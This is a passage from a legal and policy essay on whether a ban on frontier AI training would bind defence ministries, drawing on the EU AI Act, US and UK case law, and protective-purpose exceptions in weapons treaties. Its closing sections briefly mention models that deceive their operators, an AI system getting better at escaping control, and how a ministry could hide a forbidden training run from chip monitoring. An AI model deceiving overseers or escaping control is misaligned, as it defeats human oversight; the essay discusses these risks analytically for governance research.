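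Under an agency-based exclusion, the ministry would not have to explain why it was training a model. It could train one to run its own payroll, or one for the ministry of health. The contractor would be less sure of being covered, because it would have to argue that its work counted as the government's own activity. A state could remove that problem by hiring the engineers directly or by moving a whole civilian laboratory into the ministry.

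If a law covers only models placed on the market, everyone at the base would be exempt, although this could depend on the form of the contract. In the example, the ministry owns the chips and has the model developed for itself, so there may be no sale of a model. If the contractor had instead trained the model on its own premises and sold it, it would arguably have supplied the model commercially, which could count as placing it on the market under the EU's definitions.

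The same gap would protect any private company that trained a model and kept it in-house. A serious development ban would have to close it, because otherwise a company could build superintelligence as long as it did not sell it. The drafters would have to regulate training itself, and then either specify whether the ban covers the army or leave that question to the courts.

### The reasons for leaving armies out

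Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act gives the official reasons for excluding military and national security uses from the Act. Public international law already governs military activity, and the recital describes it as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. National security remains each member state's responsibility and has its own operational needs and national rules. Secrecy is a further practical reason, because a public register of AI systems could reveal an agency's capabilities to its targets.

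These are good reasons to keep armed forces out of a product-safety law, but weaker reasons to exempt them from a development ban. The laws of war regulate how armed forces fight, but they do not limit the size of a training run, so a ban that deferred to them would leave military training runs unlimited. National responsibility restricts what the EU may regulate, but states can still choose to limit their own training by treaty. Secrecy remains a real difficulty, though mostly for inspecting compliance.

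Critics object even to the exclusions in product laws. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on Verfassungsblog, argues that the EU's clause goes against earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. For example, intelligence agencies and the police both work on counter-terrorism. The civil-society group ECNL (2022) complained that a draft of the Act left unclear whether it covered systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell for military purposes, and whether "military" included activities such as peacekeeping. The final wording resolves the first question in companies' favour, because the type of entity no longer matters, but it does not define military purposes any more closely.

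A later paper by ECNL (2023) offers an alternative based on international human rights treaties, which let states restrict some rights for national security if each restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The state must justify each restriction and cannot exempt a whole field from the treaty. Under a development ban that followed this approach, a ministry would have to seek permission for each training run. However, ECNL focuses on people's rights, and a run can be proportionate in its effect on rights but still too dangerous to allow.

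These laws are only indirect evidence of how a ban would treat armed forces and intelligence agencies. They mostly regulate products and uses, and exempting the army's AI system doesn't make a bank's any less safe. Legislators who accepted such exemptions may not accept them for a technology they had decided was too dangerous for anyone to build. The laws do contain ready-made exemption clauses, however, and a defence ministry would presumably ask for one. The closest precedent is the FRONTIER Act, a bill Congress has not passed, which would let a minister halt training itself to prevent a catastrophe. Its drafters still excluded the lawful activity of the federal government, though they may have taken that phrase from California's law without much thought about military training runs.

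## Does a ban bind the government if it does not say so?

A ban that never mentions the government may well not bind it. American and British courts both presume that a statute's general words do not cover the government, so anyone who wants to apply a ban to a defence ministry must show that the legislature meant to include it. Courts sometimes reject this presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court once held that a wiretapping ban covered federal agents, although the president found a way around the ruling.

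### The American presumption about "person"

American courts start with the Dictionary Act, a federal law that supplies default definitions for other federal laws. It defines "person" to include individuals, companies and partnerships, among others, but does not list the federal government.

The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue "any person" who defrauds the federal government. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens*, a citizen had sued a state agency under the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) held that the agency was not a "person", because the word does not include a sovereign government unless something affirmatively shows that Congress meant it to.

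Congress passed the original version of that law in 1863, mainly to stop contractors from defrauding the government during the Civil War, and expressly exempted members of the armed forces. Congress removed the exemption in 1986, but the Court held that the new wording, "any person", still did not cover states. By the same reasoning, deleting a military exemption from an AI bill would not be enough to make the ban bind the Pentagon.

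The Court extended the presumption in *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The Postal Service wanted to challenge a company's patent through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. It argued that the presumption should only protect the government from liability, not deny it a benefit. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use the procedure. It added that the presumption is especially strong when a law would impose a new liability on the government, as an AI ban would. The majority also refused to treat the agency as a "person" merely because doing so would further the statute's broad purpose.

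A much older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), had the opposite result. Federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' telephones and testified about what they heard, although the Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could intercept a message and disclose it without the sender's permission. The government argued that Congress was unlikely to have meant to hamper federal detectives. The Supreme Court held that "no person" included federal agents and reversed the convictions.

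The justices accepted that general words in a statute often do not cover the government, but confined the rule to two situations. In one, the statute would take away a recognised right or interest of the government, and even then they applied the rule less strictly to officials than to the government itself. In the other, covering officials would be absurd, such as applying a speed limit to a fire engine on its way to a fire. Wiretapping fitted neither situation, and the Court relied instead on an opposing principle, that general words do bind the government when a statute is meant "to prevent injury and wrong".

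### Does "no person or entity" include the Pentagon?

A court deciding whether the Sanders-Casar phrase "no person or entity" covers a federal agency would first look for a definition. If the statute defined either word to include agencies, that would settle the question, but the sponsors' summary contains no definition.

Without one, the presumption would probably exclude the Pentagon from "person". "Entity" is more likely to cover it. In ordinary English an agency is an entity, and since companies already count as persons, the extra word ought to add something. The patent laws at issue in *Return Mail* offer support for both readings. In one provision Congress wrote "any person, including any governmental or nongovernmental entity", which shows that an entity can be governmental, but also suggests that Congress knows how to mention the government when it wants to. The Court cited another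 provision, which uses the phrase "persons or entities", as an example where "person" excludes the government, but did not discuss whether "entities" covers it.

The penalties weaken the argument that the ban covers the Pentagon. Sanders and Casar would imprison "persons" and subject "entities" to the corporate death penalty, which suggests that they used one word for people and the other for companies. In *Stevens*, the Court treated punitive damages as a sign that Congress had not meant to make states liable, because courts presume that governments are not subject to such damages. The Pentagon's lawyers could make a similar argument about the corporate death penalty.

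The best reply comes from *Nardone*. A ban on machines that humans might be unable to control is surely meant to prevent injury, and the injury would be the same whoever built the machine. The Pentagon would have a weak case if it compared itself to the fire engine and claimed that it needed a forbidden system to stop a rival's. A fire engine speeds to put out a fire, but an army that built superintelligence would create the danger the law was meant to prevent.

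Under the more recent cases, the Pentagon as an institution probably has the better argument that the ban does not bind it. The ban would apply more easily to its officials, because *Nardone* applied the rule of exclusion less strictly to individual officials. But this would matter only if the bill's prison terms covered officials, and press reports suggest that they may not.

Congress could avoid much of this by banning the act without naming who commits it. The opinion in *Nardone* quotes a 1935 decision, *United States v. Arizona*, about a law that forbade building dams and other structures in navigable waters without the consent of Congress. The federal government was building a dam and argued that the law restricted only private parties, but the Court disagreed. Justice Sutherland, who dissented in *Nardone*, accepted that result because the law on dams did not contain an ambiguous word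 like "person".

Sanders has already used this kind of wording in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. Its main sentence, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, imposes a moratorium on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" without mentioning a person or an entity. A development ban could likewise provide that no training run above 10^25 operations may take place in the United States.

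### A smoking ban in a British prison

British law calls the executive government the Crown, which includes the Ministry of Defence. A statute binds the Crown only through express words or "necessary implication".

A prisoner named Black tested this rule in *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). He had heart disease and complained that staff and inmates at his state prison smoked where the Health Act 2006 prohibited it. He wanted prisoners to have a confidential telephone line for reporting breaches to the local councils that enforced the ban. The government replied that the ban did not bind the Crown, so the councils could not enforce it in the prison. The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed, though "not without considerable reluctance".

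This had the odd result that private prisons had to obey the ban but state prisons did not, even though the prison service had assumed that the law applied. A parliamentary committee had noticed the gap while the bill was before Parliament and called the government's failure to mention it "extraordinary". Ministers replied that, by convention, legislation does not usually bind Crown land.

Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, asked whether Parliament "must have meant" to bind the Crown, given the statute's words, context and purpose. A public benefit is not enough to show this because, as an earlier court had pointed out, every statute is supposed to serve the public good, so an exception for beneficial laws would cover them all. This makes the British test harder to satisfy than *Nardone*'s principle about preventing injury. But a court can find that the Crown is bound even if the statute's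 purpose would not otherwise fail completely, and it may consider how far the government would comply voluntarily. The deciding fact in the smoking case was that another part of the same Act expressly bound the Crown, so Parliament could easily have done the same for smoking.

Whether a British ban on superintelligence bound the Crown without mentioning it would be a closer question than for a smoking ban. A smoking ban still protects people in other buildings if government offices are exempt, but a single military training run could produce the danger that Parliament wanted to prevent everywhere.

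A treaty would strengthen the argument further. Lady Hale endorsed an earlier ruling that a law on coroners bound the Crown, because otherwise inquests would not have met Britain's human rights obligations. A law implementing a treaty promise not to conduct frontier training would also be meant to meet an international obligation. The treaty might not settle the matter, though, since Britain had also joined a convention on tobacco control before it banned smoking. The Ministry of Defence successfully relied on the presumption in a 1990 case about whether it could cone off part of a Scottish road without the local authorities' permission.

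The UK Supreme Court declined to reverse the presumption because Parliament had drafted so many statutes with it in mind, but urged Parliament to consider reversing it. If Parliament did, future drafters would have to write any exemption for the Crown into the statute and presumably defend it in debate.

### Statutes that mention the government

Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The nuclear law is much clearer than their summary about whether it binds the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids "any person" to develop or possess an atomic weapon "except as provided" in a section that authorises the government's own programme. The Act's definition of "person" includes government agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Energy has since taken over the Commission's weapons work.

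The Pentagon therefore cannot build a bomb unless the president authorises it to. The Act also exempts some defence work from licensing, including reactors that the Pentagon acquires for military purposes with the president's authority.

This is about the closest existing model for an AI monopoly, because it reserves the work for one named developer and bans it for everyone else, including the army. A national law for an international monopoly could name the international developer instead of the Commission and leave out the president's power to authorise others.

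The American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is less clear. It bans chemical weapons for "any person", but lets federal agencies keep and transfer them pending destruction. One could argue that Congress would not have exempted agencies from a ban that did not cover them, so an agency that made new weapons would break the law. But legislators sometimes add exemptions just to be safe. The statute's definition of "person" also lists American states and foreign governments but not federal agencies. It does end with the words "other entity", so the meaning of "entity" would matter here too.

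The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 binds the Crown. British laws that bind the Crown often limit the consequences for the government, as the smoking judgment illustrates with three other statutes:

- Under the Health Act's rules on controlled drugs, the Crown commits no crime when it breaks them, but the High Court can declare its conduct unlawful. Individual civil servants can still be prosecuted.
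- Scotland's separate smoking ban works in the same way, and a local council can ask the court for the declaration.
- The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also binds the Crown, but a minister can exempt it by order "in the interests of the safety of the State".

A court declaration would be of some use against a ministry's secret training programme. It would end the ministry's claim that its work was lawful, which the engineers and contractors involved depend on. A fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another. But a declaration would not turn off any chips, and someone would have to find out about the programme before asking a court for one.

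### Enforcing a ban against one's own agencies

The wiretapping ban shows how the government can still claim an exception after a court rules that a law covers it. In his *Memorandum for the Attorney General* (1940), dated 21 May, President Roosevelt agreed with the ruling's broad purpose and said that wiretapping by government agents was almost bound to lead to abuse. But he added that he was "convinced" the justices had never meant the ruling to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation".

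Roosevelt then authorised wiretaps in national defence investigations. Their purpose was to prevent espionage and sabotage, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024). *Nardone* had made no exception for national defence.

The courts could do little to stop these wiretaps. The justices had enforced the ban by excluding the recordings from criminal trials, which matters to a detective who wants a conviction but not to an agent who only wants information. A military AI laboratory would be even harder to restrain this way, because it could use its models for years without needing a judge to accept anything they produced.

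In *Lee v. Florida* (1968), the Supreme Court could not find one reported prosecution of a law enforcement officer under the wiretapping ban since 1934. The attorney general might be just as reluctant to charge officials under an AI ban, and the president could pardon anyone convicted.

Government lawyers sometimes restrain other agencies. The Navy thought it could legally record private calls on telephones it controlled, for use in spying and sabotage prosecutions. Attorney General Jackson advised the Navy secretary not to adopt that view, in a letter that the Knight Institute has published as *Wiretapping by Members of the Naval Intelligence Service*. But Jackson was also the attorney general who received Roosevelt's memorandum.

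Private citizens could try to sue, but secrecy makes this difficult. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. Someone who objected to a secret training run would have trouble proving that the run existed, let alone that it had harmed them personally. The Court also accepted in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that the government can refuse to hand over evidence that would reveal military secrets. In Britain the usual remedy would be judicial review, which Lady Hale described as expensive, slow and out of reach for most people.

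Legislatures can use a more practical tool, their control of the budget. In 1933, Congress used a Justice Department funding law to forbid wiretapping in Prohibition cases. A similar condition on defence spending could forbid the Pentagon to pay for frontier training, without any need to argue about the meaning of "person". Congress would still have to know what the money was buying. A training run could appear in a classified budget as ordinary computing, and only a few members and their staff could ask about it.

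Whistleblowers might alert Congress. American law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, but the executive can obstruct this route. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition. The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general. An engineer who instead took classified evidence to a newspaper would risk prosecution, possibly by the department that had declined to prosecute the people running the programme.

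### Contractors and American states

A contractor cannot rely on the presumption about "person" in its own right, because the Dictionary Act defines the word to include companies. Its protection would have to come from the agency that hired it. Under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor is generally not liable for work that the government validly authorised and directed. But an agency cannot validly authorise what Congress has forbidden it to do, so this defence depends on whether the ban binds the agency. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects makers of military equipment against some injury claims when they follow the government's specifications, but it would be of little use against a criminal charge.

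A contractor might do better by showing that officials had told it the work was legal. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river could try to prove that the Army Corps of Engineers had misled it about the law. The contractor in the earlier example, which read the ministry's legal opinion before training a model on a military base, could make a similar argument. Its case would be weaker because the Corps administered the pollution law, while the ministry was only the customer. The contractor also could not use this argument to defend new training after a court had rejected the opinion.

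The government could instead order the work under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which protects companies from "damages or penalties" for complying with its orders. It is uncertain whether this would excuse a crime that Congress created later. Congress can also protect contractors retroactively. After the attacks of September 2001, American telephone companies helped the government intercept communications without court orders, and customers sued them. In 2008 Congress passed a law protecting the companies from those lawsuits. An AI company that expected similar treatment would have less reason to refuse a military contract.

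An American state could not ordinarily fill the gap with its own ban. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, states may not regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly permits it. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection extends to a federally owned facility even when a private contractor runs it. The data centre on a military base in the example fits that description almost exactly.

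Congress can permit states to regulate federal agencies. After the Supreme Court held in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) that Kentucky could not require federal facilities, including army bases, to obtain its air pollution permits, Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that federal agencies had to comply with such state rules. It also let the president grant exemptions in the "paramount interest of the United States". Without similar consent for AI, a state ban might still stop a contractor from training a model in its own data centre, as long as the ban did not single out federal contractors or obstruct federal work. The contractor could avoid the ban by moving the project to a federal base.

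## What do weapons treaties let states keep for protective purposes?

Weapons treaties have to bind armed forces, because armed forces own most of the weapons. Several of these treaties still let a state keep a little of what they ban so that it can test gas masks, develop vaccines or train soldiers to clear mines. A protective-purpose clause permits otherwise forbidden materials or work for defence against the weapon. A defence ministry that failed to win a full exemption from an AI ban might well ask for a similar clause, and it could cite these treaties as precedents.

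### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). In Article I, which NTI reproduces, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of any type or in any quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

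The exception is therefore part of the treaty's definition of what it bans. A military laboratory that keeps a small sample of a germ to test a vaccine needs no waiver, because the ban doesn't cover that sample. But the state must be able to justify both the kind of germ and the amount. The treaty sets no numerical limit, and a reasonable amount depends on the work. Developing a vaccine for a whole army may take more of the germ than testing a detector.

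Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This ban has no exception for protective work. A state may therefore keep an agent for protective work but not a weapon designed to deliver it, although there have been disputes about copies of weapons built only for tests.

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. States have agreed to exchange information each year about their biological defence programmes, but this agreement is not legally binding. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. In practice, each government first decides for itself whether its defensive work is justified, and usually nobody else can check.

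### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 controls its exception far more closely, though it starts from a similar definition. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, explains that the second condition protects against abuse of the first. A government could claim that its nerve agent is for testing gas masks, but it would struggle to justify holding far more than the tests require.

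Article II(9), in the text published online by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, permits four groups of purposes:

- Peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine.
- Protective purposes, meaning those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.
- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuelling a rocket.
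- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The words "directly related" exclude deterrence from what the treaty means by protection. A state therefore cannot justify keeping nerve gas by arguing that the stock might deter its enemies from using theirs.

Stricter rules apply to the chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 1, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these rules in full. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never have more than one tonne of them, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Even within these limits, it may hold only as much as it can justify.

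A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a "single small-scale facility", where limits on equipment make mass production impractical. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, but this output still counts towards the state's one-tonne total.

These rules are stricter for protective work than for medicine or research. A medical or research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare itself or accept inspections. A defence laboratory has no such exemption, so even a few grams for testing masks must come from one of the two declared facilities.

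A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before the facility begins operating. Every year it reports what the facility made and what it plans to make next. Article X of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* confirms the right to develop means of protection, but also requires each state to report on its protective programme every year, so that other states have some idea of what the programme is for.

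Inspectors then visit the facilities and may install monitoring instruments. At the 10 kg facility, they check that it makes only declared chemicals, that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any. A new facility cannot open until the state and the OPCW agree on detailed inspection procedures.

If a state suspects hidden work elsewhere, it can request a "challenge inspection". The OPCW may give the suspected state as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither state takes part in that decision. The inspected state can propose alternatives to full access. This is part of "managed access", in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

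The convention has no general exception for national security. It also forbids reservations to its articles (conditions a state attaches when it joins), so a government cannot join while exempting its army. A state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 90 days' notice and state what those events are. Withdrawal therefore gives other governments a warning they would not get from a secret exemption.

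### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention has a simpler clause, which lets a state keep or transfer anti-personnel mines to develop techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying mines, and to train people in those techniques. The state may keep no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for these purposes. *Article 3*, a page on the treaty's official website, quotes the clause and describes how states have applied it.

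The Mine Ban Treaty's exception for retained mines gives no figure. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch recalls that the negotiators hotly debated whether to have the exception at all. At a seminar on alternatives to live mines, he argued that the number absolutely necessary is zero (Goose, 2024, *Presentation to Mine Ban Treaty Seminar*). Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained* provides some evidence for his view. It lists 99 states that keep no mines, including 37 that once had stockpiles and can presumably still clear minefields.

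Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets a state keep or transfer mines but not make them, even for training. An army can therefore train with old mines only until they run out. By contrast, the biological and chemical weapons treaties both allow new production for protective work.

States must report each year on the mines they keep, though some have let their reports lapse. They have also agreed to review the number annually. The treaty has no routine inspections, but its members can vote to send a fact-finding mission.

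### Nuclear fuel and submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides states into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty does not forbid them to keep making weapons for themselves. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

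The treaty openly exempts some states based on their status. An AI treaty could do the same by letting states that already train frontier models continue while all others stop. The proposals for a development ban do not do this. Even Scher and colleagues' draft, which gives the United States and China a veto on the agreement's council, applies the ban to both.

The second nuclear exception concerns inspection. The treaty requires safeguards on "peaceful" nuclear activities and bans nuclear explosives. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, it does not prohibit non-explosive military uses of nuclear material, such as powering a submarine. The committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement therefore had to decide what would happen to inspections when material was put to such uses.

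Its answer is paragraph 14, available in a copy of the agreement hosted by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. A state can take material out of safeguards while it uses the material in a military activity that the treaty does not forbid. The state must first do several things:

- It tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
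- It makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives in the meantime.
- It agrees with the IAEA on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. They resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
- It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency would know how much uranium was outside safeguards but would have no right to learn what the navy was doing with it.

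No country has yet concluded an arrangement under the paragraph for a submarine, but Australia, Brazil and South Korea are all in talks with the IAEA, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

Australia plans to acquire submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. The three countries told the IAEA about their plans in September 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Discussions continued in Australia in March 2026 and included the programme's site and facilities, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

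Brazil is building its own submarine and has a separate agreement with Argentina and the IAEA that calls for "special procedures" in such cases. Brazil (2022) reported in a working paper that it had submitted a first proposal for these procedures in May 2022. Four years later, the two sides have not agreed on them.

South Korea formally notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it intended to start its own talks on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The two sides held their first technical consultation on 8 October, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. China objected at an IAEA board meeting in November. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China wants the board and all member states to decide how the agency monitors the submarine fuel, while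 the United States says the agency already has authority to negotiate. The AUKUS countries take the same position as the United States, but they promise to bring Australia's finished arrangement to the board, according to FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

In the same statement, Britain argues that the drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that Australia's arrangement will let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives. But in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, calls the paragraph a loophole that creates a "safeguards gap", because the agency can lose track of enriched uranium once it leaves routine inspection. He also worries about the precedent for other states. How serious the gap is will depend on the arrangements, which may include more checks than the paragraph requires.

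### The clauses compared

| Clause | Purpose | Quantity | Place | Declaration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful | Whatever the purpose justifies | Any laboratory | Yearly, as a political commitment | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 rules | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | 1 tonne per state | For protective work, the small-scale facility and one other that may make 10 kg a year | Before opening, then yearly | Routine, plus challenge inspections |
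| Mine Ban Convention, Article 3 | Mine detection, clearance and destruction | The minimum "absolutely necessary" | No limit | Yearly | Fact-finding missions only |
| Standard safeguards agreement, paragraph 14 | Non-explosive military use | No limit | No limit | Total quantity and composition | Suspended during the military use |

Only the chemical weapons treaty has both a numerical limit and inspectors. Inspectors can check whether a stock exceeds one tonne without determining what the government intends. They would find it harder to apply the phrases "no justification" or "absolutely necessary" in other treaties, because states can disagree about how much defence a country needs.

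### What would "protective" mean for AI?

An AI treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording and permit frontier training "directly related" to protection against forbidden AI systems. The most obvious use would be training a dangerous model to test defences against it. A government might want to know whether its monitoring tools would detect a model that deceives its operators, or whether its networks would survive an attack by a model better at hacking than any it can buy. Researchers already train small models with deliberate faults to test whether they can detect the faults. Most of that work would fall below the proposed compute ceilings, so the clause would matter mainly for larger training runs.

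A defence ministry might also want to use AI itself as a defence. A model that finds and repairs flaws in military software protects the army's networks, but finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting one. Chemical defence mostly avoids this problem because protective equipment such as gas masks cannot be used as a weapon. The chemical weapons treaty can therefore grant a broad right to develop means of protection with little risk to its ban. The same right in an AI treaty could permit almost any frontier model that a ministry described as defensive.

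Some ministries would go further and claim they needed superintelligence because a rival might be building it. Wording like "directly related" ought to exclude this argument, as it excludes a deterrent stock of nerve gas. Without such wording, the exception would apply to every state that distrusted its neighbours.

There is still a decent case for a narrow clause. Defences tested only against weak models may fail against strong ones, just as a mask never tested against real nerve agent may leak. The clause would also give armed forces a lawful way to study what they fear. Without one, some governments might refuse to join, and others might join and do the work in secret. If the treaty confined the work to a declared site, as the chemical weapons rules do, a large military run anywhere else would be a breach whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to argue that point with the ministry.

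The main objection is that a small chemical sample is far from an arsenal, while a single trained model is already the full capability. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the convention. A state that keeps a few kilograms to test masks would need factories and time to build an arsenal, and inspectors would have a chance to notice. But a treaty that let each state keep just one dangerous model for research would permit the capability it was meant to ban. Anyone with access to the model's file can copy it quickly and at little cost, and testing does not use it up.

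A model may also be dangerous before anyone decides to use it as a weapon. Supporters of a ban worry about systems that humans cannot control, and such a system might do harm while it is being tested. Sarin can leak from a sealed container, but it cannot become better at escaping, as an AI system might.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI than chemical weapons are, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of a germ from a small sample. A limit on the quantity held would therefore offer much less protection than it does for nerve gas. But the biological weapons treaty, unlike the chemical one, has no inspectors, which limits its usefulness as a model for AI.

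Drafters could respond by limiting the number of chips at the permitted site rather than the number of models. A model does nothing until someone runs it, and running many copies takes many chips. The limit would help only while the model file stayed at the site, because a copy taken elsewhere could run on any suitable chips that the state kept for lawful work.

A ban could also follow the landmine treaty and let armed forces keep old models without training new ones. Scher and colleagues' draft would do roughly this. A military laboratory could test its defences against the most capable models available when the ban began. The tests would gradually become less useful if someone secretly trained a better model, but the laboratory would not add to the danger by training one itself.

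Scher and colleagues would require states to get an international body's permission before starting any new run above the ceiling. The Chemical Weapons Convention is less strict, letting each state approve its own protective facility and then notify the OPCW. The stricter rule makes sense for AI because inspectors who find too much nerve agent can have it destroyed, but if they discover a forbidden model after training, they may never know how many copies exist.

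Paragraph 14 would be a particularly bad model for AI. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example could take its 5,000 chips out of monitoring for a lawful military task, such as planning supplies, as long as it told inspectors how many it was taking. Nuclear inspectors depend heavily on accounting for material, so if a state secretly diverts uranium, they may find some missing when the fuel returns. But training a model does not use up chips. The ministry could spend a little over three weeks on its forbidden run and then return all 5,000 chips to monitoring, and counting them would not reveal the run.

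## What have states done with such exceptions?

States seem to have kept best to exceptions that set a numerical limit and let outsiders check compliance. Where an exception had neither feature, some governments stretched it, and the Soviet Union used peaceful research as cover for a large weapons programme. That was a plain violation, which the government hid and denied. More often, a state has openly claimed an exception and others have disputed whether it applied. Better wording can help settle such disputes, but it does little against a government that lies about what it is doing.

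### Germ weapons

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. It then expanded its germ-weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

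This broke the treaty under any reading of the word "protective". The exception still helped the Soviet government, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon, and no inspector could enter to check. Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories.

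The American case is harder to judge. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed secret research that mimicked the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, describes three projects:

- The Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It reportedly wanted to see how easily others could do the same, and whether so small a plant would give itself away. The factory made only harmless substitutes.
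- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, after failing to buy a real one on the international market. The model had no fuse.
- The Pentagon planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, so that it could test the American vaccine against it. It had asked Moscow for a sample and not received one.

RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive. Officials said that government lawyers and other agencies had reviewed the work and that Congress had been briefed. Their case was reasonable, since a bomb without a fuse is not ready for use and it is hard to test a vaccine against a strain without having that strain.

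Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". The bomb is the hardest of the three projects to defend, because the protective exception covers germs but not weapons to deliver them. The government could answer that the ban covers devices designed for hostile use and that it had designed this one for a test. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to complain if another country had done the same, and that other governments would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence.

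No court or inspectorate had the job of choosing between these readings, and European governments kept quiet in public. James Leonard, who led the American delegation to the treaty negotiations, said that marginal violations seldom become big issues unless some party raises them for unrelated reasons.

Weeks before the story broke, the United States had rejected a protocol meant to strengthen enforcement of the treaty. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied that the secret projects had anything to do with the rejection, but complained that the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense". The United States had also left the bomb project out of its yearly declarations under the treaty, according to *Project Clear Vision* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weak source. If that is right, the voluntary exchange of information failed in the kind of case it was meant for.

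### Gas in a Moscow theatre

In October 2002 armed attackers took hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. The aerosol killed 125 people, according to Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, which describes the operation as the only large-scale use of such chemicals.

Ending a siege is police work, so Russia could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement. But the type and quantity of the chemical must still fit that purpose. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in 2018 that these chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" when used as an aerosol. A dose that puts one person in a crowded theatre to sleep may kill another.

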